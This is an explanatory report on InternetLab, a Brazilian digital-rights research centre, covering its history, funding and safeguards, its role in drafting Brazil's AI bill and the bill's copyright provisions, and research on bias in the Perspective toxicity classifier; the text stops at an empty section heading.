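# InternetLab, the São Paulo internet policy research centre, and Brazil's AI bill

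## InternetLab's history, people and funding

InternetLab is a non-profit research centre in São Paulo, Brazil. It studies how digital technologies affect human rights and uses the results to influence legislation, court rulings and company policies. Three legal researchers founded it in 2014, and its staff have since worked on surveillance, online violence against women, the liability of internet platforms, election campaigns, copyright and artificial intelligence. One of the founders, Mariana Valente, sat on the commission of jurists that drafted the text on which PL 2338/2023, Brazil's bill for a general law on AI ("the AI bill"), is based. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, and in October 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies.

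Brazil's Congress has two houses, the Senate and the Chamber. A bill that one house passes goes to the other, and any amendments made there go back to the first house. The Supreme Court (STF) rules on whether laws are constitutional. The Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections and issues binding rules for campaigns. Two statutes come up constantly in InternetLab's work. The Marco Civil da Internet, of 2014, sets out the rights and duties of internet users, providers and the state, and its Article 19 covers when platforms are liable for what their users post. The LGPD, the general data protection law, governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data. Congress passed it in 2018, and it came into force in 2020.

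### Founding and areas of work

The founders link their decision to the Marco Civil becoming law in 2014. In a directors' letter, InternetLab (2017) recalled that the same year brought NetMundial, an international conference on internet governance, and that internet users had become a majority of Brazil's population a few years earlier. The letter's signatories, Dennys Antonialli, Francisco Brito Cruz and Valente, were researchers linked to the University of São Paulo (USP). They wrote that the university's bureaucracy had kept them from advocating effectively, which required more money and autonomy. They were also unhappy with Brazilian legal scholarship, which in their view relied too heavily on courtroom practice and textbooks, and with lawyers' poor grasp of how the technology worked. They decided to use research as their form of advocacy, collecting evidence about Brazilian practice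 and taking it to judges, legislators and companies.

Brito Cruz and Valente kept their ties with the University of São Paulo (USP). According to the biography in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2019), the transcript of a congressional hearing, Brito Cruz founded USP's study group on law, internet and society and coordinated it from 2012 to 2014 and again from 2016. Valente coordinated it in the years between, according to her CV at the University of St. Gallen.

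In 2017 InternetLab had four research areas and a team that monitored policy. InternetLab's *2020 Annual Report* gives five areas:

- Privacy and Surveillance, on what states and companies do with personal data, including police access to it and facial recognition.
- Freedom of Expression, on the legal limits of online speech and on how platforms moderate it.
- Information and Politics, on digital campaigning, disinformation and the use of voters' data.
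- Inequalities and Identities, on how gender, race, class and other social divisions shape people's use of technology, with much of the work on hate speech.
- Culture and Knowledge, the newest, on copyright and access to knowledge.

AI is not one of the five. The directors named AI, privacy and discrimination as a theme for 2018 and 2019, and planned to draw on the privacy and inequalities teams for it. In 2020 the centre contributed to the public consultation on Brazil's national AI strategy. Its AI work has thus grown out of older concerns with data protection and discrimination.

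InternetLab had a team of 20 at the end of 2022, including four directors and two interns, according to its *Annual report 2022* (2024). Almost two thirds of the team were women and half were Black. A 2020 policy requires the centre to recruit through affirmative action if women fall below 50% of its researchers, or Black and Indigenous people below 30%.

### Changes of leadership

Antonialli was the first executive director and served on the board with Brito Cruz and Valente. The programme for RightsCon (2019), an annual conference on human rights and technology, still listed him as executive director. By the 2020 yearbook, only Brito Cruz and Valente remained on the board.

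A larger reorganisation came in 2021. Brito Cruz became executive director, with the power to nominate the other directors, according to InternetLab's yearbook for that year (InternetLab, 2023). Valente, who had taken up a professorship at St. Gallen in Switzerland, became associate director and supervised research and international work. Two heads of research, Fernanda K. Martins and Heloisa Massaro, also became directors.

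The reform also changed who chooses the leadership. A General Assembly of members elects the executive board every three years. Just before the reform, its only members were the two directors it elected, Brito Cruz and Valente. Three people from outside the management then joined: João Brant, a researcher on communications policy; Silvana Bahia, a director of the technology-inclusion organisation Olabi; and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília. They held a three-to-two majority until about the end of 2022, when Brant left for the federal government, where he became secretary for digital policies. His departure left two directors and two outsiders, and InternetLab's *Relatório anual 2023* (2025) describes the search for a fifth member as still under way.

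The 2023 yearbook still lists Brito Cruz as executive director. The next on record is Fernanda Campagnucci. In 2025 mySociety, the British civic-technology charity behind the TICTeC conference, introduced her as InternetLab's executive director and said she had previously led Open Knowledge Brazil from 2019 to 2024, so she must have arrived in 2024 or 2025. She is the first person known to have held the job without being a founder. She trained as a journalist, took a doctorate in public administration, and led projects on transparency and data governance at São Paulo's city hall, where she worked from 2013 to 2019.

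*Executive Director of InternetLab Joins Brazilian President's Advisory Council* (Costa, 2025) reports that the official gazette of 4 August 2025 carried Campagnucci's appointment to the Council for Sustainable Economic and Social Development (CDESS) for 2025 to 2027. The council brings together business, trade unions, social movements and civil society organisations to advise the president and draft recommendations, but it cannot legislate. An ordinance of 22 July had already put her on the advisory board of the government's committee for digital transformation. There she represents a coalition, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, alongside people from two other organisations, so what she says is not simply InternetLab's position.

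### Where the money comes from

The yearbooks break income down by type of funder and give only percentages. The table combines the figures for 2016 and for 2020 to 2023.

| Year | Foundations and NGOs | Development agencies | Companies | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 71% | – | 28% | 1% (individuals) |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 9.8% | 19.7% | – |
| 2021 | 85.0% | 4.7% | 10.3% | – |
| 2022 | 66.7% | 21.8% | 11.5% | – |
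| 2023 | 72.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% (financial returns) |

Companies' share of InternetLab's income fell by about two thirds between 2016 and 2023, mostly before 2022. The final drop is overstated because InternetLab counted financial returns as income only in 2023. Without those returns, companies supplied about 10.5% of that year's income.

InternetLab's corporate funders have mostly been platforms. In 2016 they included a law firm, Pinheiro Neto Advogados, as well as Google Brasil. The only businesses on the funder lists for 2021 to 2023 are Google, Meta (listed as Facebook in 2021), WhatsApp, Twitter and TikTok. Google gave institutional funding, meaning support for the organisation as a whole, in all three years, while the others paid for particular projects.

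InternetLab's funding had changed by 2025. Its website lists two institutional funders for that year, the Ford Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. The project funders include the Rockefeller Foundation, the Wikimedia Foundation, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a law firm and WhatsApp. The site lists Google, Meta, TikTok, the Open Society Foundations and the US National Endowment for Democracy as former funders. Meta is still connected to a 2025 funder, however, because it owns WhatsApp.

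Figures for InternetLab's grants are available only from its funders. The Ford Foundation approved $125,000 in November 2014, the year InternetLab was founded, for research on internet governance, free speech and gender. In 2016 it gave another $250,000 for research on unequal access to the internet and for training journalists. It then gave general support of $500,000 for 2019 to 2021, followed by $353,000 for 2021 to 2023. Its current grant, *General support for advancing digital rights with a social justice perspective*, is the largest, at $800,000 from November 2024 to October 2028. That is $200,000 a year, less than the 2019 grant provided annually, but it secures funding for four years. The five grants total just over $2 million.

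InternetLab spent 70.1% of its money on research in 2020 and 75.8% in 2021, chiefly to pay researchers and partners. It is also a modest funder of partner organisations, which received more than a fifth of its 2021 budget.

### Platform money and the safeguards against it

Platforms have partly funded InternetLab, which advises courts and legislators on how far platforms should be held responsible for their users' posts and tests the tools platforms use to moderate speech. A company could benefit from this funding without dictating any findings. Researchers who hope for a renewed grant might ask less critical questions, and being listed as a funder may in itself make a company look like a supporter of digital rights.

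InternetLab's answer is partly strategic and partly a set of rules. The centre argues in its 2020 yearbook that platforms design the spaces in which people exercise their rights, so researchers need working channels to them to request information, demonstrate risks and point out inconsistencies. In 2017 the directors stated two conditions for all funding: independence in designing and carrying out projects, and freedom to publish any analysis or institutional position. In 2020 they turned their practice into a written policy on relations with funders. It bars money that requires party-political activity or that one could reasonably regard as favouring private interests over the public interest. The centre may check any new funding against these criteria beforehand. For large grants the check is compulsory and must involve the Audit Committee, whose members come from outside the association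 and also approve the annual accounts. A separate policy covers individual conflicts of interest.

There is some evidence that InternetLab is independent of its funders. In 2020, its researchers published a critical study of Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, while Google was one of the centre's institutional funders. WhatsApp was also funding the centre that year when it warned of privacy risks in a bill that would have regulated private messaging apps. I would not count this as evidence for or against its independence, because an organisation devoted to privacy had good reasons to take that view without WhatsApp's money.

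The published safeguards show that rules exist and that people outside the management take part in the larger decisions, but not how the rules work in practice. The yearbooks leave out how much each company gave, what size of grant counts as large, and whether the centre has ever turned a funder down. The percentages also exclude ties that involve no grant. For instance, Valente's CV lists a seat on TikTok's Trust and Safety Council for Brazil in 2021 and 2022, a personal role that ended before TikTok appeared among the project funders in 2023.

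Data Privacy Brasil, a research association that often works with InternetLab, discloses more about its funding than InternetLab does, because it publishes its budget in reais. In 2021 it had R$2.37 million, of which R$498,750, or 21%, came from the private sector. That is twice InternetLab's corporate share for the year. Data Privacy Brasil's *Política de Financiamento Ético* (2021) also requires a group of reviewers to examine any proposal above R$200,000. IRIS, another Brazilian internet research centre, also receives platform funding. It names TikTok and Meta as project funders and says that no funder has a right to approve results before publication.

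### Networks in Brazil and abroad

InternetLab's closest domestic ties are with the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 40 Brazilian digital rights organisations to which it belongs. In 2022 InternetLab's researchers attended weekly meetings of the coalition's working group on platform regulation, where members planned joint action before Congress, the Supreme Court and the Electoral Court. Positions from these meetings are the coalition's, so they are weaker evidence of InternetLab's views than the papers it publishes under its own name.

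InternetLab also belongs to AlSur, a comparable alliance of Latin American organisations, which is listed among its project funders for 2025. The Global Network Initiative differs from AlSur in that its members include technology companies as well as human rights groups, academics and investors. InternetLab worked with the initiative on a business and human rights project that led in 2020 to a good-practice guide for companies that use facial recognition. The initiative was also a project funder in 2023.

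InternetLab joined the Network of Centers, an academic network that it described at the time as a collaboration among research institutions, including Harvard's Berkman Center, for teaching, debate and studies across countries and disciplines. The network appears in the yearbooks up to 2023 but not in the website's current list.

InternetLab does much of its international work through individual projects. *InternetLab*, a partner page on the website of the British group Privacy International, describes their joint work on online political advertising and on the privacy of women who receive Bolsa Família, Brazil's main welfare benefit. From 2021 InternetLab also coordinated a study, supported by the Arcadia Foundation, of whether copyright law in several Latin American countries permits text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works. The same question came up again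 in the debate on the AI bill.

The centre also makes submissions to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. It commented on the board's first Brazilian case in 2020 and made further submissions in 2021. Its most recent submission, *Contribuição sobre as estratégias de verificação de informação na América Latina* (2025), concerns ways of verifying information in Latin America. It draws on a study of how people in the region use platforms, which sources they trust and what they think of measures against disinformation. InternetLab did the study with Rede Conhecimento Social, a Brazilian research partner, as part of a project that Stellenbosch University coordinates and Canada's IDRC funds.

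## InternetLab and Brazil's AI bill

The national AI strategy (EBIA), to which InternetLab contributed in 2020, sets goals for government policy and is not a law. Congress was meanwhile considering PL 21/2020, a bill of mostly general principles. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021 under an urgency procedure. *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (García and Venturini, 2024) describes it as the first AI bill in Latin America to get past the committee stage, and reports that the Coalizão Direitos na Rede criticised the Chamber for leaving so little room for public participation.

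Two other AI bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021, were already waiting in the Senate. Its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, wanted a single text to replace all three, so on 17 February 2022 he appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a substitute, which is a full rewrite of a bill.

### The jurists' commission and its draft

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the jurists' commission. Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member in charge of the text. According to the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission heard more than 50 experts in twelve panels over four days in April and May, and received 102 written contributions. It then split into five subgroups, which drafted provisions on:

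- concepts and principles
- rights and governance rules
- risk categories and impact assessment
- measures to encourage innovation
- supervision and enforcement

The members approved the result unanimously on 1 December 2022. Five days later they delivered a report of more than 900 pages, with a draft law of just over 40 articles.

At the December meeting, Mendes described the draft's three pillars, as recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). One was a set of rights for anyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's level of risk. People would have the right to know that they were dealing with AI, to have its decisions explained, and to contest decisions with legal or other significant effects. They would also have rights to human participation in decisions, the correction of discriminatory bias, and privacy.

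The draft also graded AI systems by risk. It banned three kinds: those using subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger themselves, those exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability to the same end, and those used by public authorities for universal "social scoring". Systems classed as high-risk because of their use would be allowed only with extra duties. These included systems used in hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, medical diagnosis, the justice system and border control.

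The remaining pillar set governance duties for those who supply or operate AI. Some transparency duties applied to every system. For high-risk systems, the draft also required documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests and measures against bias. Public bodies would have to consult the public before using a high-risk system.

The draft had a separate rule for live facial recognition. Police and other security bodies could use it in public places only if Congress first passed a specific federal law that met conditions set in the draft. In the Senado Federal's *6ª* (2022), the transcript of the commission's sixth meeting, Mendes reported that speakers on the risk panel had named facial recognition for public security among the uses that the law might need to ban. The draft compromised by prohibiting this use for the time being and leaving the final decision to a later Congress.

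The commission also moved away from PL 21/2020 on liability. That bill generally required victims to prove fault, and the experts at the hearings firmly criticised it. Under the jurists' draft, suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be liable for damage without proof of fault. For other systems, the law would presume fault, and the company would have to disprove it.

### Mariana Valente's role

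Valente, then InternetLab's associate director, coordinated the subgroup on measures to encourage innovation. Mendes thanked the five coordinators for producing several chapters of the draft. The section on innovation mainly allowed regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try out systems under supervision, and set out a rule on text and data mining. Valente's subgroup very probably wrote the first version of that rule, since it fell within the subgroup's subject.

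She knew the subject well. The Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) shows that on 29 April she and another member, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, moderated the panel that covered copyright and data mining. She also supervised InternetLab's research during its Latin American study of the subject. Her subgroup is the clearest route by which InternetLab's expertise could have reached the bill.

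It is much harder to establish how much of the final wording was hers, because other members merged the subgroups' drafts, the full commission approved the result, and much of the argument took place in private. The Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records a remark by Claudia Lima Marques, another member, at the closing session that they had spoken little in the public meetings and done a great deal in the others.

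Valente appears to have served as an individual expert. The final report lists the members by name, without their organisations, and as moderator she thanked speakers on behalf of the commission. A footnote credits two researchers from Data Privacy Brasil with helping the subgroup on risk, but Valente's subgroup has no such note. No one spoke for InternetLab on the twelve panels, although Data Privacy Brasil and IRIS both had speakers.

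Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, had recently joined InternetLab's General Assembly, so both she and Valente, one of the commission's five coordinators, had formal roles at the centre in 2022. In the transcripts, Mendes appears only as rapporteur. Her seat in the Assembly is a reason to disclose the connection, but it does not make the draft InternetLab's work.

### Who got a hearing

In July 2024, InternetLab's journal published García and Venturini's study of the commission's hearings. Both authors work for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, so the analysis is theirs, not InternetLab's. Venturini had spoken on the panel about bias and discrimination.

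García and Venturini built a database of the speakers and written contributions, assigned each one to government, academia, the private sector, civil society or a category for individuals, and recorded where each institution was based. Because a non-profit association counts as civil society even if it exists to represent companies, they added a second classification by interests, which separates bodies such as the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) from other non-profits.

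Counting business associations as civil society would understate how much of the hearings went to business, and so make the commission's claim to have heard a balanced range of views look stronger than it is. The speakers included people from the CNI, the banking federation Febraban and the technology associations Brasscom and P&D Brasil, as well as from Google and Meta.

In February 2022 more than 50 civil society organisations complained to the Senate's president that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists. The hearings were partly a response to such criticism, and the final report stresses the speakers' racial and gender diversity. But the Senate published no data on the speakers' race or gender, and García and Venturini chose not to guess from names, so they could not test that claim.

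### From the draft to the Senate vote

Pacheco introduced the jurists' text as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. The bill went to the Senate's temporary AI committee (CTIA), chaired by Carlos Viana with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. The committee considered 197 amendments before approving a new version on 5 December 2024.

Digital rights groups had tried to influence the text from the beginning, and in 2022 members of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which then had 51 organisations, sent the jurists a joint contribution. Mendes said that in many of their written contributions, civil society and academics had urged the commission to prohibit certain uses of AI. These demands are not evidence of InternetLab's position on the bill.

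Industry mainly argued that the rules should depend on what a system does. At the April 2022 hearing, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, speaking for P&D Brasil, contrasted a self-driving vehicle that sows seeds on a farm with a self-driving car on a public road. He warned that heavy obligations on low-risk industrial uses would hurt Brazilian companies as developers and as customers. He also wanted liability to reflect each supplier's share in a product, since a small start-up may provide only one of its many components. The jurists' draft partly addressed these concerns by basing obligations on risk, but the resistance continued. Shortly before the committee's vote, the news site Brasil de Fato named the CNI, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents.

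Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* reports that large technology companies lobbied hard against a passage that classed the AI systems of internet services such as Google and Facebook as high-risk. Gomes left the passage out, so the platforms won their most important point. His text kept a national system for AI supervision, coordinated by the data protection authority.

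The government and the opposition then reached a deal that allowed the committee to vote without a roll call. They had disagreed over requirements that AI systems respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation, and Gomes withdrew some passages to secure agreement, according to Brasil de Fato. A commentary in Brasil de Fato criticised the version the committee had read out on 28 November for extending simplified duties to more kinds of system, including some that support innovation in industry, and accused the government of helping to dismantle the bill. The full Senate passed the text on 10 December.

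### Copyright and data mining

Companies train AI models on large collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Researchers use similar methods to look for patterns in, for example, thousands of scientific articles. Both normally have to copy the works first, so they may need permission. In Mendes's summary of the 2022 hearings, a professor warns that people who mine data in Brazil often work at the edge of the law.

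The jurists proposed a fairly broad exception. The version now before the Chamber is narrower and adds a duty to pay. The comparison below draws on the jurists' explanatory statement and on the articles of the bill that the copyright specialist Luca Schirru quotes in *Audiência Pública*.

| | Jurists' draft (2022) | Text before the Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine works without permission | Research institutions, journalism, museums, archives and libraries; others in specific situations | Scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries |
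| Main conditions | No expressive purpose; compliance with international conventions | Lawful access; no commercial purpose; no more use than necessary; no harm to owners' economic interests |
| Payment | No duty to pay in the explanatory statement | AI developers must pay rights holders for other uses |

Congresso em Foco listed journalism among the beneficiaries of the exception in Gomes's report, but Article 63 as Schirru quotes it no longer includes it, and he asks why. Restoring it would still not cover most newspapers, because the exception also rules out commercial purposes.

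The case for an exception is that data mining extracts information from a work and does not replace it. Allan Rocha de Souza, a copyright scholar who spoke on Valente's panel, argues that mining neither makes a book or film available to the public nor competes with its sale. Some evidence suggests that permission requirements hold research back. A 2021 study by Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, cited by Schirru, found that data mining makes up a smaller share of research in countries where academics need the rights holders' express consent. That supports an exception for researchers, but has little bearing on whether companies should be allowed to train commercial models for free.

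Artists complain instead, in Schirru's summary, that a technology that competes with them was trained on their works without permission or payment. Article 65 requires developers to pay for protected works that they use in mining, training or development. Rights holders must be able to negotiate individually or collectively, and may allow the use for free. They have also lobbied the Chamber directly. EGEDA Brasil, which collects payments for owners of audiovisual rights, submitted recommendations that Schirru had prepared for it.

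Sérgio Branco, a director of the research institute ITS Rio, argued against Article 65 at a congressional hearing on 3 August 2026, transcribed in the Senado Federal's *12ª* (2026). He said that under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors who object to a use abroad must rely on the law of the country where it takes place. A company could therefore train its model in a country that allows this for free, then offer the finished product in Brazil. Brazilian authors would receive nothing, and Brazil would lose the investment.

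Branco added that even if Brazil managed to charge for training abroad, large companies could afford the licences while start-ups and non-profits might not. He also pointed out that the money would go to rights holders, so the many authors who have transferred their rights could lose work to AI and receive none of the payment. He proposed that developers disclose their training sources in aggregate and that any payment rules vary with a company's size.

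The relocation argument depends on other countries keeping their rules permissive. Branco noted that the European Union allows mining only in certain cases and that American courts are still deciding when training counts as fair use. He did not estimate how much training Brazil could lose. His point about authors holds wherever training takes place, and it is the stronger objection to a measure meant to help artists.

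Schirru would treat research mining and commercial generative AI separately. Mining produces patterns and correlations, while commercial generative AI can produce substitutes for the works it was trained on, so the law could leave mining free and charge for commercial generative AI. He is also working on a progressive charge on generative AI systems in the market as an alternative to copyright payments, perhaps based on subscriptions or gross revenue. The money would go to national science and culture funds, which could support public AI research, cultural projects and a basic income for creative workers. A charge on the finished product would still apply if the company had trained its model abroad, and the money could reach authors who have no licensing deal. The plan is at an early stage, and the tax base is undecided.

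### InternetLab's 2025 report on AI

InternetLab published its own study of AI in culture, education and childhood, *Impactos setoriais da Inteligência Artificial*, in October 2025. Campagnucci, Tavares and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 documents, interviewed 17 experts (seven on culture, six on childhood and four on education) and discussed a first version at four workshops in July 2025. Schirru was among the interviewees, and Valente and Brito Cruz contributed to the report.

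The risks listed in the culture chapter include the replacement of human work and the improper use of protected works. Its proposals include stronger copyright exceptions for uses in the public interest, pay for authors, proportionate transparency, and support for Brazilian and open-source AI. InternetLab treats access to knowledge and authors' income as joint aims, much as Schirru does.

In the report, Campagnucci and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on data from richer countries may fit Brazilian classrooms badly and reinforce racial discrimination. One interviewee asked how such a model would handle the law that requires schools to teach Afro-Brazilian and Indigenous culture. They advise against generative AI in critical uses such as university entrance exams, because its workings are opaque and its results are less reliable than those of older marking software. They also criticise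 the lack of specific rules for public bodies that adopt AI, which leaves schools to choose tools with little transparency. For children, they discuss age checks, impact assessments, a duty of care for developers and a say for young people in how companies design these tools.

The study maps expert opinion and does not measure AI's effects on pupils or artists. It favoured documents from international bodies, civil society and universities over individual analyses, in order to identify the main policy debates. It acknowledges that most of the claimed benefits for education still lack evidence. The study is therefore a better guide to InternetLab's priorities than to the size of the problems.

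### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee on 29 April 2025. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Luísa Canziani as the committee's president and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. They planned to hold hearings until September, with speakers of differing views on each panel, and then write a report for the committee to debate and vote on. The hearings kept to the timetable, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve between 20 May and 30 September.

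Ribeiro's report took much longer. At the August 2026 hearing, ten months after the committee's previous one, Patrícia Blanco, chair of Congress's Social Communication Council, said the council was still waiting for it. Silvana Bahia, who had joined InternetLab's General Assembly with Mendes, spoke that day for her own organisation, Olabi. She was concerned that people increasingly ask AI systems questions instead of visiting different websites, which gives whoever controls the answers great power over what the public knows.

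The bill was still with the deputies in October 2026, and the copyright articles were still open to amendment.

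## Studies of algorithms, surveillance and online violence

In June 2019, before the Senate appointed its jurists, InternetLab published the first results of an experiment with Perspective, Jigsaw's AI moderation tool. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes published the journal paper, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, in 2021. They ran tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists through Perspective, which rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the white nationalists'.

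### How Perspective scores a text

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The staff concluded that abuse drives people out of online conversations and that human moderators could not keep up with the volume of comments.

A website sends Perspective a piece of text and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity. The main attribute is toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The toxicity score estimates how likely a reader is to see the text that way. It does not measure severity, so a text that scores 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6.

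To train the model, Jigsaw paid crowdworkers to rate comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. A neural network then learned which words and combinations of words tended to appear in comments rated toxic, and Perspective gave higher scores to new texts that contained them. It scored each text without the earlier messages or any information about who was talking to whom.

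This method had caused trouble from the start. Abusive comments often mention minorities, so the model came to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), an audit of the tool, reports that in August 2017 "I am a white man" scored 0.66 and "I am a white woman" scored 0.77. Jigsaw drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as examples of harmless text. The audit found clear improvements on the sentences that critics had complained about, but other false alarms and misses remained.

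### Drag queens and white nationalists

Dias Oliva and colleagues collected more than 114,000 English-language tweets from the accounts of contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race* (an American television contest for drag performers), white nationalists and other public figures. They compared the accounts' toxicity levels and then read tweets to find out what explained the scores.

Their main result applies to many of the drag queens, not all of them. InternetLab later stated it more broadly in a submission to a Colombian court, *Contribuição do InternetLab ao Expediente T-8.764.298*. There, Brito Cruz, Martins and colleagues write that the drag queens' profiles rated as potentially more toxic than those of white supremacists, without saying how many did. The paper's narrower wording is safer to rely on.

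Part of the explanation was that Jigsaw's correction had not solved the old problem with identity terms. Words such as "gay", "lesbian", "queer" and "sissy" still counted as potentially toxic whatever the context. The rest was how drag queens talk to each other. Linguists use the term "mock impoliteness" for rude expressions that are not offensive in context. Friends in many groups insult each other for fun, but in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) write that the habit also helps LGBTQ people build a thick skin, because they get used to hostile words among friends before they hear them from enemies.

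One of the paper's examples is a tweet by the drag queen Darienne Lake about someone appearing on a television singing contest: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." "Bitch" is an insult in most of the comments a crowdworker would have rated, so it raises the score. Here it refers to a friend whom Lake is congratulating. Much of the evidence for that is in the words "proud" and "love", and a reader who knew nothing about drag would probably understand. It is harder when one drag queen calls another by a homophobic slur and adds nothing kind, because a reader can tell that no harm is meant only by knowing their relationship, and Perspective had no information about relationships.

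The paper also has examples of the opposite error, racist tweets by white supremacists that received low scores. Ordinary readers do find such comments toxic, which weakens the defence that Perspective measures rudeness and not hatred. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compares Perspective's scores with people's ratings. Among comments that people rated as toxic but Perspective scored low, attacks on identity were the largest group, at 39%. Among comments that Perspective scored high but people did not mind, 82% contained profanity. Perspective thus gave too much weight to swearing and too little to politely phrased contempt, as Dias Oliva and colleagues had seen in the tweets they studied.

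### Limits of the comparison

The researchers chose the accounts by hand. Contestants on a show that rewards witty insults do not represent LGBTQ people, or even drag queens, in general. White nationalists with a public following had good reason to word their tweets carefully, since Twitter could suspend them, and some of the cruder accounts may have disappeared before 2019. Both choices probably made the drag queens look worse by comparison. The selection matters less for the narrower claim that Perspective can give friendly speech a high score and racist speech a low one, which a few clear examples are enough to establish. Those examples cannot show how common the errors are.

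The tweets were also American and in English, which limits what anyone can conclude from them about Brazil. Jigsaw added Portuguese to Perspective after 2017, but Rieder and Skop found no information on the data or partners behind that version. They suspected that the models for other languages had less training data and could be less accurate.

A high score also does not mean that anyone removed the tweet. Leiden Science Magazine's *AI* cites the research for the claim that drag queens are the group Twitter bans most often, but the researchers measured scores and did not count bans. Whoever uses the tool decides what happens after scoring. El País showed commenters a warning before they posted, and the New York Times helped develop software that sorts comments for human moderators. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation. On Twitter, outside developers could connect Perspective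 to the function for hiding replies, which does not delete tweets.

Some sites immediately publish comments that score below a set threshold and hold the rest for review. On such a site, a drag queen's joke would be held while a calmly worded racist comment appeared immediately. The study gives good grounds to worry about this, but one would need the platforms' own records to know how often it happens.

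### Later tests and the end of Perspective

Australia-based researchers Suzor and Nelson, of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, retested 20 examples from the paper. Ten were harmless tweets that Perspective had wrongly flagged, and ten were politely worded hate speech that it had missed. The major toxicity models had improved somewhat, but the set was still difficult for them. Large language models, given a prompt with a definition of hate speech that takes systemic discrimination into account, classified roughly 70% to 80% correctly on the first attempt. They did very well when they reasoned step by step and the researchers combined the results of a dozen or more attempts.

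This suggests that much of the 2019 problem came from a particular generation of classifiers. But 20 examples are very few, and because Perspective had failed on all of them, they can't be used to estimate its overall error rate. The newer models' training data may also have included the paper.

Other classifiers of the older type share this weakness. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, tests two of them, and both give their highest toxicity ratings to examples with reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use. Drag expressions such as "throw shade" can score just as high. One of the two classifiers was trained on comments released by Jigsaw, so it may reproduce some of Perspective's errors. It filters the text used to train language models, where a false alarm could remove queer speech from the data without any user noticing.

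The research on German is more relevant to whether the American results hold in other countries. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, scored about 2.7 million tweets from eleven European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To check whether Germans were just ruder, they translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, and the median fell from 0.132 to 0.012. The scores of Italian tweets hardly changed in translation, so the translation software is unlikely to explain the drop. With the same threshold for removal, a site would on average have moderated four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translation.

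Nogara and colleagues did not run this test on Portuguese, but they mention earlier research in which Perspective rated Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory as more toxic in German and Portuguese than in English. The tool itself may account for some of the difference for German, and a Brazilian researcher would want to rule that out for Portuguese.

People who share an identity often disagree about reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur against their own group, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement within the three groups ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Perspective's scores matched the annotators' judgments poorly. For two of the slurs, the scores were closer to those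 judgments when annotators assumed that the post's author was an outsider.

The participants came from networks of people who work in AI, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that the results hold for everyone. But the participants' disagreement matters for any attempt to repair such tools. The meaning of the Darienne Lake tweet is plain, and its high score is a mistake. When members of a community cannot agree on a post, however, there is no single right answer to train a model on. Showing the model more of the conversation may not help either, since Jigsaw's *Research* page lists a finding that more context changed many human ratings but did not seem to make toxicity classifiers more accurate.

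Jigsaw is closing Perspective, which will run until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests from new users in February and attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. Once the service closes, researchers will no longer be able to rerun the drag queens' tweets through it. They will also lose a shared measurement tool. More than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar mentioned Perspective by January 2024, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses its closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure.

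For websites that need a replacement, the choice matters a great deal. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems, including Perspective and several large language models, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences and found that whether a sentence counted as hate speech depended heavily on the system.

### Schools, intimate images and election campaigns

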